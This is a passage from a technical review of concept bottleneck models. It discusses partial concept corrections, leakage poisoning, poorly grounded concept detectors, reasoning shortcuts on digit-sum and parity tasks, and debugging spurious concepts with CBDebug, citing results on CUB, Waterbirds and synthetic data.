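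The theorem is consistent with Espinosa Zarlenga's caveat about the two conditions and is not a counterexample to his intervention loss. If the activation recorded the narrowing directly, the model would be just as accurate before the correction and would make no errors after it. Training with the intervention loss would favour that solution.

### Partial corrections on CUB

The intervention loss rewards good predictions only after a full correction. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises each single correction that makes the prediction worse:

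L_mono = E[max(0, L_S∪{i} − L_S)]

L_S is the label loss after the user has corrected the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. The penalty is zero if the next correction helps or makes no difference. S and i are sampled at random during training, because 50 concepts allow more than a quadrillion sets of corrections. The monotonic loss adjusts only the label predictor and the unnamed activations, so the model can't reduce the penalty by changing its concept predictions.

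To test both losses, Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 attributes so that some sets were much more informative about the species than others. For each set, they trained three hybrid CBMs: one with neither loss, one with the intervention loss, and one with both. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, using each photograph's stored annotations.

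Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average cross-entropy by 0.0198. With the intervention loss, correcting them all lowered it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still included at least one intermediate state that was worse than no correction. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this share to 51.4%.

Harm was frequent but small. With the intervention loss alone, the worst intermediate state found for each model raised the loss by 0.0054 on average, which is like lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to about 49.7%. With both losses, the average increase was 0.0004. An order counted as harmful if the loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate point, so the 91.2% includes increases too small for any user to notice. These losses are averaged over the test photographs, and the increase for a single photograph could be much larger.

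The benefits were also slight. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss by only about a third as much as the worst intermediate state had raised it. Corrections barely changed these models' predictions, for better or worse, perhaps because of the annotations. Verghese and colleagues used the crowdworkers' noisy labels for each photograph, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga used majority-vote labels for each species, which are more informative about the species. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models whose predictions depend strongly on their concepts.

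Label accuracy was about 78% in all three versions. The intervention loss made the concept predictions slightly worse, raising their mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156. Adding the monotonic loss lowered it to 0.146. Harm also tended to be greater when the concept set explained less about the species, although the association was modest.

Verghese and colleagues ran a second experiment on artificial data with five named concepts, where they could test every order of correcting them. With neither loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The intervention loss again removed the harm from full correction but not from partial correction. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%.

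Their explanation is that the label predictor is fitted to certain combinations of concept scores and unnamed activations, including the encoder's typical mistakes. A correction changes the score but not the activations, which can produce a combination that did not occur in training. Training with the monotonic loss includes many such mixtures. Verghese and colleagues caution that real users won't choose concepts at random, so the harm may be higher or lower when concepts are corrected in the order users would actually choose.

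### Leakage poisoning

Corrections may be most valuable when an image differs from those in the training data. A radiologist can often see a bone spur in a grainy X-ray that an encoder misreads. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) simulated such corrections, for example on bird photographs with added random noise.

With every concept corrected, an ordinary CBM was as accurate on the noisy photographs as on the clean ones, but a CEM was still significantly less accurate on the noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this failure leakage poisoning. In an ordinary CBM, a correction replaces the concept's score with a constant, so after full correction the label predictor receives the same input however noisy the photograph is. In a CEM, a correction only selects one of a concept's two vectors, and the model computes both from the photograph,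 so any distortion from noise remains. A hybrid CBM has the same weakness because corrections don't change its unnamed activations.

The researchers propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that knows only those concepts' true values, whatever the images look like. If wing colour alone identifies half the birds, a model should identify at least half of them once a user corrects the wing colour, even in very noisy photographs.

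This standard conflicts with the usual remedy for missing concepts. Leaked information can fill the gaps in a concept list only if it survives a correction, but if it survives, it can also carry the distortion to the label predictor. The researchers' own model, MixCEM, keeps the leaked information when the encoder is confident and reduces it when the encoder is uncertain. For each concept, it learns one fixed vector for presence and another for absence, then adds an image-specific part r(x) to each:

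vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) · r(x)

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. At p = 0.5, H(p) is one bit and the image-specific part disappears. At p = 0.95, about 71% of the image-specific part remains. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM responded much better to corrections than earlier models, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

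The safeguard works only if the encoder becomes less certain when an image is unfamiliar. Noise had this effect on the bird photographs, but an encoder can also predict a concept wrongly with high confidence when an image is unfamiliar. At a probability of 0.99, 92% of the image-specific part remains, so most of the distortion would still reach the label predictor after the user corrected the concept.

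## Concept detectors that rely on the wrong evidence

An encoder can give a wrong concept score with high confidence on an unfamiliar image because it never learned to detect the concept itself. Grounding is the link between a concept score and the evidence in the input that makes the concept true. A well-grounded "black beak" score comes from the beak, but a badly grounded one may come from the wings or the background and still match the annotations almost every time.

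### Reading a beak from a wing

Suppose 1,000 training photographs contain these combinations:

| | Black beak | Other beak |
|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 480 | 20 |
| Other wing | 20 | 480 |

An encoder that predicts "black beak" whenever the wing is red, regardless of the beak, is correct on 960 of the 1,000 photographs. It will have the same 96% concept accuracy on any test set with the same mix of birds. Using the beak would lower the concept loss only on the 40 photographs where the bird has just one of the two features. If wings are large and beaks are small, the encoder may learn to use the wing first, and learning more may then lower the loss only slightly.

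If the model is then used in a region where all four combinations are equally common, the "red wing" score is as accurate as before, but the "black beak" score is right only half the time. It is wrong for every bird that has just one of the two features.

Leakage overlaps with this fault but is distinct from it. In the example, the "black beak" score reveals the wing colour completely (one bit), while the true beak colour reveals about 0.76 bits, so the score leaks a little. Without the 40 exceptions, the two concepts would be identical in the data and the leakage would be zero, but the encoder would still be ignoring the beak. Leakage measures are therefore least able to detect bad grounding when the correlation is strongest.

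A concept detector can also rely on misleading evidence that isn't one of the annotated concepts. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. A detector trained on correct "wings" labels may still learn to respond to the blue, and comparing the annotated concepts with each other wouldn't reveal this.

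Many weak clues can also replace one strong one. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* gives a bound for a predictor that never looks at the concept in question. Suppose it knows s clues, each present in at least a share β of the images. When a clue is present, it gives the wrong value for the concept at most a share α of the time. The predictor's error can then be as low as

α + (1 − β)^s

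The second term is the chance that no clue is present, assuming the clues occur independently. With ten clues, each present in 30% of images and wrong 5% of the time, the error is at most about 8%. An encoder trained on the usual 112 bird concepts has 111 possible clues for each concept, namely the other concepts.

### Evidence from saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that contributed most to a model's output. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* presents such maps for the wing pattern, leg colour and bill shape of birds in CUB, using training photographs for which a joint and an independent CBM both predicted the concept correctly. The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods highlighted the legs for leg colour. Training the independent CBM's encoder without the class label, which limits leakage, therefore did not make it rely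 on the right parts of the image.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, measured how far the most salient pixel lay from the relevant part of the bird in an independent CBM with 97% concept accuracy. The average distance was around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. A randomly chosen pixel would be about 114 pixels away on average if the relevant part were at the centre of the image, and further if it were anywhere else, so the saliency maps did little better than chance. The bird's eyes were often among the most salient features, whatever the concept.

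However, saliency maps are disputed evidence. The 100-pixel figure comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network one layer at a time. For most bird parts, Integrated Gradients, another popular method, gave distances about a third longer on the same model. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* cautions that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to CBMs. A scattered map may mean that the model uses the whole bird, or that the method is noisy. A more direct test is to change part of the image and see whether the score changes.

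### Hiding and removing parts of the image

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect the concept's score. To test this, the researchers blacked out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept, and measured the average change in the score, which ranges from 0 to 1. They used bird images and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

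| Images | Model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On the bird images, hiding the part a concept describes affected the model's prediction hardly more than hiding an unrelated part. In one example, the model predicted the same tail colour after the tail was hidden, which the researchers attribute to it inferring the colour from the head or body. Patches in the average colour of the training images gave similar results to black patches, which are unnatural and may themselves affect a model's predictions.

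The researchers recommend CEMs and a probabilistic variant as better at respecting locality, but the masking results barely support this. The CEM's bird scores barely changed under either kind of patch. On artificial images of triangles and squares, hiding the right shape changed the ordinary CBM's score by 0.500 and hiding a wrong one changed it by 0.052. For the CEM, the figures were 0.380 and 0.355.

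A worst-case test on the same artificial images further supports the recommendation. Changes outside the right region could move the ordinary CBM's scores across their whole range, and the CEM's by up to 0.72. The shapes in these images were independent of each other, so a model can be sensitive to the wrong region even when the shapes are uncorrelated. More generally, small changes to an input can alter the concept scores without changing the predicted label.

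Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a bird photograph. Their models still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. Two of the three predictions remained confident after the researchers removed the whole head. This is a single photograph, but it rules out that the models were relying only on the area around the bill.

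### What happens when the correlation breaks

If a detector uses one concept as evidence for another that usually occurs with it, it should be less accurate on images that contain only one of the two. Heidemann and colleagues compared accuracy on such images with accuracy on images that contain both concepts or neither. For bird concepts with a strong positive correlation, accuracy was lower when only one was present. For concepts that rarely occur together, accuracy was higher when only one was present. The comparison needs images that don't fit the correlation, and these are scarce when the correlation is strong. Among 903 possible pairs of traffic-sign concepts, only 18 had enough such images.

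To control the correlation, they generated pictures that each contained two to four simple 3D shapes. They varied how often a torus (a ring) appeared with an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), then tested the models on pictures in which the two shapes appeared independently of each other. The models always recognised the torus, but their accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, it dropped at weaker correlations. For a model trained on half the data at a correlation of 0.89, an ordinary test set with the same correlation did not reveal the fault.

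They also trained models on pictures in which two shapes always appeared together or not at all. The table gives accuracy on pictures without that correlation:

| Shapes that always occurred together | First shape | Second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Cube and cone | 45.1% | 99.8% |
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |

For some pairs, the model learned only one shape, probably the one with more distinctive features, and used it for both names. For others, it learned neither shape properly. Accuracy also fell on shapes outside the pair. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy on cylinders fell to 80.7%, perhaps because a model that never learns what a cube looks like also misses features that cubes share with cylinders.

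Real birds don't have every combination of attributes, so *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to create new ones. The benchmark contains 38,400 pictures of 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. Given a modified Blue Jay, a CBM returned exactly the concepts it had learned for ordinary Blue Jays. The table shows how often models detected the new attribute and how often they correctly stopped reporting the old one.

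| Model | Training labels | Concept accuracy on CUB | New attribute detected | Old attribute dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | per species | 95.9% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Joint CBM | per species | 96.1% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| CEM | per species | 77.9% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| Independent CBM | per photograph | 81.6% | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| Human volunteers | – | – | 94.0% | 96.8% |

Bader and colleagues describe every model as worse than chance at detecting the new attribute, since a coin flip would get 50%. This is a little harsh, because a model that marks most attributes absent will miss new ones but correctly drop old ones. Averaged over the two columns, the independent CBM trained on species labels scores 46%, which is no better than a coin flip, but the CEM scores 66%. The volunteers averaged 95%, so the attributes were clearly visible.

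Generated pictures may differ from photographs in other ways, which could explain some of the drop. But Bader and colleagues used only species that a separate classifier, trained on real birds, had recognised in every generated test picture, so the species were still recognisable. The CBMs' errors are what we would expect if they recognise the species and then predict its usual attributes.

### When detectors use the right evidence

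Most of this evidence comes from images of birds with species-level labels, so the problem might be the data rather than the model design. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* using 10,000 images, each showing three playing cards. The concepts were the cards, such as "four of clubs", and the label was the poker hand. Every annotation was correct, and every annotated card was visible.

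When models were trained on cards drawn at random from the full deck, 70 to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. An even spread over the three cards would give 33%. When models were trained on only six fixed hands, the two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the training data did not show which name belonged to which card. The four of clubs appeared in two hands with different cards, and its detector still used the right card. The models trained on fixed hands relied more on the wrong cards, but their concept accuracy was slightly higher, at 99.99% compared with 99.93% for random cards.

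These results also partly address the objection to saliency maps. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation on both the birds and the cards, and the maps highlighted the right cards, so the scattered maps for birds are unlikely to come from the method alone.

The results on real chest X-rays were less clear. Furby and colleagues trained models on the CheXpert dataset, with concepts such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. With separate annotations for each X-ray, the maps differed between concepts and often overlapped with the areas radiologists had outlined. When they restricted the data so that every X-ray with the same number of findings had the same findings, the maps for different concepts highlighted nearly the same area. But even with separate annotations, no concept had more than about 40% of its relevance inside the outlines. Concept accuracy was only 75%,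 and software had extracted the training annotations from written reports, which introduces errors.

Furby and colleagues conclude that good grounding requires accurate annotations and varied combinations of concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* also found that scores became more consistent as the training data included more combinations. In CUB, however, each combination belongs to one species, so removing combinations also removes species and photographs. The improvement could therefore come from greater variety, more data or both.

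Annotating each bird photograph separately is not enough to make concept detectors rely on the right evidence. In the SUB results, it made the independent CBM worse at detecting new attributes. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether a concept's strongest activation lay nearer to the right body part than to neighbouring ones. The score was 0.519 with species labels, close to chance, and only slightly better, 0.569, with photograph labels. Photograph labels correct some errors, but the crowdworkers' annotations are noisy, and the training set still lacks unusual combinations such as a yellow-crowned Blue Jay.

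### When using context misleads

A birder who recognises a cuckoo from its head knows what its hidden tail looks like. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) points out that people often reason using relationships between concepts, and treats a model's failure to capture them as a weakness. In its experiments, corrections improved accuracy more when the concepts in the data were more strongly correlated. The autoregressive encoder of Havasi and colleagues is designed to use such relationships.

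*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* rejects this defence, arguing that a score that depends on correlations can't provide a trustworthy explanation because it no longer reflects whether the concept is present. That seems too strong, since "The tail is probably brown, judging by the head" is a reasonable statement that gives its evidence correctly. But users see only the score, and most will assume that the model saw the tail.

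This assumption does the most harm when someone uses the concepts to check the label. If the model recognised the species from the head and filled in the usual attributes, "black bill, therefore Black-billed Cuckoo" reverses the order of the model's inference. The bill score came from the species, so it isn't independent evidence for the species. A model that had mistaken another bird for a Black-billed Cuckoo would also report a black bill.

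Users can also overestimate the strength of the evidence when a model infers one concept from another, because the list of concepts looks the same as if the model had detected both. Suppose a red wing and a black beak are each four times as common in one species as in another, and the two species are equally common. If the two features vary independently within each species, seeing both makes the first species 94% likely. If the model detected only the wing and inferred the beak from it, the right figure is 80%.

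Inferring concepts from context also fails in unusual cases, where users most need an explanation. For example, a patient may have only one of two findings that normally occur together. A model that infers the second finding from the first will report both, and its explanation will describe a typical case. Furby and colleagues warn that a radiologist who assumes the model used the same evidence as she did may overlook something in the image. The shortcut would do little harm if she only wanted a quick guess about a typical patient.

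### Improving the grounding

The simplest remedy is to give more weight to images that break the correlation. Heidemann and colleagues did this for the icosphere, training a separate model for each shape. At a correlation of 0.88 with the torus, accuracy on uncorrelated images rose from 93.4% to 97.0%, and at 0.94 it rose from 71.9% to 80.6%. The method needs some images that contain only one of the two concepts, and they tested it only on one correlated pair at a time. Training separate models doesn't guarantee good detectors. In the SUB experiments, a CBM with one model per concept detected only 0.39% of the new attributes, apparently because it marked nearly everything absent.

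Other remedies specify which part of the image the model should use for each concept. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each bird attribute to one body part, so that a beak concept is predicted only from the model's representation of the beak. Training then aligns these representations with the marked positions of body parts. With positions marked in fewer than 60 photographs, well under 1% of the training images, the model reached about three quarters of the pointing accuracy it achieved with positions marked in every image. Species accuracy hardly changed with the number of marked photographs and was close to that of a fully supervised model even with none, so high species accuracy does not show that the model has located the parts correctly.

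For models with no human concept annotations, *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a prototype, or typical pattern of image features, for each concept. A vision-language model estimates which concepts match each patch of the image, and training pushes each concept's score to depend on the patches that resemble its prototype. Jeon, Lee and colleagues tested this by comparing saliency maps with marked regions, and by blacking out a concept's region to see whether its score fell. They report better localisation than earlier models of this kind on birds, other animals, cars and skin disease, with similar label accuracy.

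A detector that points to the right place may still not measure the right property. In a deep network, the features at one position usually contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a score read at the beak can depend on the wing. A detector for black beaks can also respond to the beak's shape instead of its colour if black beaks in the training photographs are usually long. Replacing only the colour, as in SUB, would expose both faults.

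## Shortcuts: correct labels from concepts with the wrong meaning

A detector that infers the beak's colour from the wing still predicts most beak colours correctly. Some models predict nearly all their labels correctly even though most of their concepts are wrong.

A neural network has learned a shortcut when it solves its training task using a feature that tends to occur with the right answer but isn't the reason for it. If nearly every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, a network can learn to recognise snow instead of wolves. It will do well on similar photographs but miss a wolf in a meadow.

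A reasoning shortcut is a solution that gives correct labels from concepts with the wrong meaning. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. A network predicts concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light" from the camera image, and a hand-written rule makes the car stop if either is present. (Such combinations of networks and logical rules are called neuro-symbolic.) The training data contain the right actions but no concept labels, so the network can predict "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, and the car will still stop whenever it should.

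Whenever the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is false. This becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concepts under a different rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an emergency rule that lets the car proceed if no pedestrian is on the road. With a pedestrian ahead, the network predicts a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be worthless, because it would apply only to the concept *named* "pedestrian".

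### Four sums and five misread digits

Suppose a model recognizes the digits in two handwritten images and adds the results. The addition is fixed, so the model only has to learn to recognize digits. Its training data contain four pairs of digits, labelled with their sums but not with the individual digits.

| Pair | Correct sum | What the model reads | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 5 and 1 | 6 |
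| 4 and 6 | 10 | 9 and 1 | 10 |
| 4 and 8 | 12 | 9 and 3 | 12 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 7 and 3 | 10 |
| 0 and 2 (new) | 2 | 5 and 7 | 12 |

The model misreads every digit and still gets all four training sums right. Its first wrong answer comes on the new pair.

If the model reads 0 as t, the first sum forces it to read 6 as 6 − t, the second forces it to read 4 as 4 + t, and the other two force it to read 8 as 8 − t and 2 as 2 + t. Each reading must be a digit from 0 to 9, so t can be any whole number from 0 to 5. Six sets of readings therefore fit the training data, but only the one with t = 0 is correct. More images of the same four pairs would not rule out the other five.

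Some new pairs wouldn't reveal the fault either. For example, the readings of 0 and 8 are t and 8 − t, which always add up to 8. A pair of 0 and 2 would reveal it, because their readings add up to 2 + 2t, which is correct only if t = 0. A single labelled image of a zero would also rule out the wrong readings if the model reads all zeros alike, because it would fix t at 0 and so fix the readings of the other four digits.

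Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, describe the general problem with a formula. When the label predictor f is a fixed rule, the probability that the model gives to label y is

p(y | x) = Σ p(ĉ | x), summed over every list of concepts ĉ with f(ĉ) = y

Training on labels raises this total, but the total doesn't depend on how the model divides the probability among the lists. Nine pairs of digits sum to 10, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, and a model could read all of them as 8 and 2.

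Their remedy uses one labelled image of each digit. Training favours the pairs that give the right sum and whose digits look most like the labelled images. On a larger version of the addition task, this method identified 96% of the digits correctly, while an earlier method that searched the possible pairs without labelled images identified 27%. A few concept labels can be enough, at least when the developer already knows the rule.

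### How reasoning shortcuts differ from leakage and poor grounding

Nothing leaks in the digit example, because the model confuses the digits one-to-one and its readings therefore contain exactly as much information about the sum as the true digits do. The model also reads each digit from the correct image. Marconato and colleagues count reasoning shortcuts as failures of "symbol grounding", but they use that phrase more broadly, for any failure to connect a symbol with what it stands for.

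The "black beak" detector that looked at the wing gave mostly correct values but based them on the wrong part of the image. In a reasoning shortcut, the concept values themselves are wrong, so even a small set of concept annotations would be enough to reveal the problem, while the beak detector could pass the same check. However, developers who train a model without concept labels often have no annotations to check it against.

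### When the model also learns the rule

The addition rule was fixed, but most concept-based models learn their label predictor from data. Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to these models in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They call it a joint reasoning shortcut when a model fits the training labels as well as possible, but its concepts, its rule or both lack the intended meaning.

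Their example again uses pairs of digits, but the label is now whether the sum is odd. Each training pair has two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can fit all of these without learning the digits or the rule, by reading each digit as 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracting the second reading from the first. The result is 0 for the even sums and 1 for the odd ones. For an even digit followed by an odd one, a combination missing from the training data, the model gets −1, which isn't a valid label.

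Learning the rule makes many more shortcuts possible. For the odd-or-even task with digits up to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 reasoning shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 joint ones when it isn't. With digits up to 8, the counts are about 260,000 and 5 × 10²⁰. Most of this difference comes from rules that differ only for concept values the model never produces. If such rules count as one, the joint counts fall to about 127 and 4.2 million, roughly 2 and 16 times the fixed-rule counts.

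### Conditions for recovering the concepts and the rule

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model must learn the intended concepts and rule if it fits the labels as well as possible and four conditions hold:

- The input determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The label predictor becomes less certain when the encoder is undecided between two lists of concepts that lead to different labels.
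- No deterministic joint shortcut fits the training data. (A shortcut is deterministic if the same true concepts always produce the same predicted concepts, and the same predicted concepts always produce the same label.)

To state this formally, let α(c) be the concepts that the encoder reports for inputs with true concepts c, and let f* be the true rule. A deterministic model fits the training data perfectly if

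f(α(c)) = f*(c) for every c that occurs in the training data

The model has the intended meaning if, for every possible list of concepts,

α(c) = ψ(P(c)) and f(ĉ) = f*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(ĉ)))

Here P changes the order of the concepts and ψ renames the values of each concept one-to-one. So the encoder may reorder the concepts and rename their values, provided that the label predictor undoes both changes before applying the true rule. The number of deterministic joint shortcuts is the number of pairs (α, f) that satisfy the first equation minus the number that satisfy the other two. If this number is zero, the last condition in the list holds.

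The third condition concerns an encoder that gives probability λ to one list, ĉ, and 1 − λ to another, ĉ′. If the two lists lead to different labels, then for every λ between 0 and 1,

max f(λĉ + (1 − λ)ĉ′) < max( max f(ĉ), max f(ĉ′) )

where "max f" is the probability of the most likely label. Without this condition, a model could avoid every deterministic shortcut and still learn one in which the encoder stays undecided.

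These conditions are hard to meet. The second excludes incomplete concept sets. Developers can count the shortcuts only if they know the true rule, and they may not know it if they are training the model to learn it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the concepts' names. A model could mark striped pictures as "plain" and plain pictures as "striped" and still count as having the intended meaning, as long as its label predictor reversed the swap. Bortolotti and colleagues assume that users work out afterwards which learned concept is which. If a developer names the concepts beforehand, a model can satisfy the theorem and still give a false explanation.

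### Label accuracy and concept quality in experiments

Bortolotti and colleagues tested models on four tasks without giving them concept labels. Two used pairs of handwritten digits, labelled with either their sum or its parity (odd or even). The third used Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes, with classes such as "contains a large cube and a large cylinder". The fourth used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four actions.

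The table compares DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic model with the true rule built in, with a CBM that had to learn the rule. All values are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. Before scoring the concepts, the researchers matched each model's concepts to the true ones as closely as possible, so swapped names alone don't lower the score. To score the rule, they fed the true concepts into the learned label predictor.

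| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of digits | Rule built in | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Sum of digits | Rule learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of sum | Rule built in | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Parity of sum | Rule learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Clevr | Rule built in | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Clevr | Rule learned | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Driving scenes | Rule built in | 0.69 | 0.44 | – |
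| Driving scenes | Rule learned | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The sum task has no reasoning shortcuts, because the training data include all 100 pairs of digits and the models read each digit separately. Both models learned the digits on this task. On parity and Clevr, they predicted the labels well but the concepts poorly, even with the true rule built in. Four other models, which learned the rule instead of having it built in, scored at least 0.94 on labels in the parity task but only 0.07 to 0.49 on concepts. Two of them used only two of the ten possible digit values, which is all that parity requires.

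The driving results are weaker evidence of reasoning shortcuts because a shortcut gives correct labels, and neither model predicted the actions well. The poor concept scores could instead mean that the models hadn't learned the task.

The sum task also shows that a trained network can predict labels very well without meeting every condition of the theorem. The CBM's training included a small term that affects how the model spreads probability over the concepts. Without this term, its label score stayed at 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37.

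Bortolotti and colleagues then tried several remedies on the parity task and on Clevr. Training with concept labels improved all the measures. Supervising the rule as well, by training the label predictor on true concepts, helped little more. They also tried three methods that need no annotations: having the model reconstruct the image from its concepts, encouraging it to use all the concept values, and contrastive learning, which trains it to treat altered copies of an image alike. None of these improved the concepts or the rule, even in combination, though contrastive learning made the models less likely to merge several concepts into one.

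The digit example shows why preventing such merging isn't enough. Five wrong readings fit the four sums. Those with t from 1 to 4 give two different digits the same value, so a penalty on merging would discourage them. But the reading with t = 5 keeps all five digits distinct, so the penalty would not favor the correct reading over it.

### Accurate concepts with the wrong rule

Concept labels constrain the encoder, but not how the label predictor combines the concepts. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the predictor can use either one, regardless of which one the true rule depends on. Some combinations of concepts may also never appear in training.

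Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on the parity task, with no training pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. They trained a CBM with different kinds of supervision and then tested it on the missing pairs:

| Supervision besides the labels | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
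| Concepts and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With full concept supervision, the model still failed on most of the missing pairs. It had learned what the digits look like, but no training pair showed it what to do with an even digit followed by an odd one. Rule supervision alone didn't help, because the encoder could still misread the digits. Even with both kinds of supervision, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs when given the true digits. This score varied widely between runs.

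Checking that a model's concepts are accurate is therefore not enough to check its reasoning. The user also needs to know what the label predictor does with combinations of concepts that are rare or absent in the training data.

### Irrelevant concepts in the label predictor

A label predictor can also rely on a concept that the encoder detects correctly but that has nothing to do with the label. Waterbirds is a set of composite images made to test for this. In its training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a model can score well by detecting a beach and predicting "waterbird".

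The birder can't fix this by correcting concepts, because the photograph does show a beach and the "beach" score is right. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, instead let users remove a concept from the model. They recruited six computer science graduate students to mark irrelevant concepts in two kinds of model: PIP-Net, which learns its concepts as typical image patches, and a post-hoc CBM with concepts described in words. They used Waterbirds and MetaShift, where the task is to distinguish cats from dogs and the misleading clue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

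Just removing concepts can fail because the remaining ones may still carry information about the background, or because the model may have relied so heavily on the removed ones that it can't do well without them. Retraining on the same data can make the model rely on the background again. After users removed concepts such as "beach" and "harbor", the retrained post-hoc CBM used "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

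Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the removed concepts to change the training data. It first scores every training image for those concepts. It then gives more weight to images that don't fit the link between the concepts and the label, and less to images that do. To find the weights, it shuffles the labels to destroy the link and trains a classifier to tell the shuffled examples from the originals. If the classifier gives an example probability η of being shuffled, the weight is η / (1 − η). Finally, it mixes pictures of the removed concepts into images with low weights without changing their labels, for instance by blending bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

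One user's choices gave the 56 waterbirds on land an average weight of 7.1 and the 1,057 on water an average of 0.6. This raised the share of land backgrounds among waterbirds from 5% to about 39% by weight. The share among landbirds was still about 88%, so the weights weakened the link between background and bird type but did not remove it.

The table shows accuracy for the group on which each model did worst, such as waterbirds on land:

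| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug did best in every column. Its largest gain, for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, is also the least certain, because the 51.9% result has a standard deviation of 16 points. The method also treats a concept as irrelevant for every class or for none, so it can't handle a concept that matters for some classes and misleads for others.

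The user sessions were an easy test of whether people can spot shortcuts, because participants were told that the models had learned some and that the post-hoc CBM's concept list included likely candidates. Even so, pairs of users who judged the same post-hoc CBM agreed on only 51% of their choices for Waterbirds and 45% for MetaShift. For PIP-Net, where users saw image patches instead of words, agreement was 98% and 82%.

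### A general fault or a fault of concept-based models?

Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcuts aside because ordinary networks learn them too. His argument is convincing for irrelevant concepts in the label predictor. An ordinary network can also classify birds by their background without its output revealing this, while a concept-based model that lists "beach" among its reasons gives the user a chance to notice. Enouen and Galhotra also argue that concept-based models aren't immune to shortcuts, but that those that discover their own concepts can make the shortcuts explicit.

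This advantage depends on accurate names. In Enouen and Galhotra's MetaShift model, the five most important concepts for "cat" included both "long whiskers" and "short whiskers", before and after the repair. Those for "dog" included both a long and a short snout. The scores may respond to whiskers and snouts of any length, or to something else about cats and dogs, and a user who decides which concepts to keep by their names can't tell what the scores respond to.

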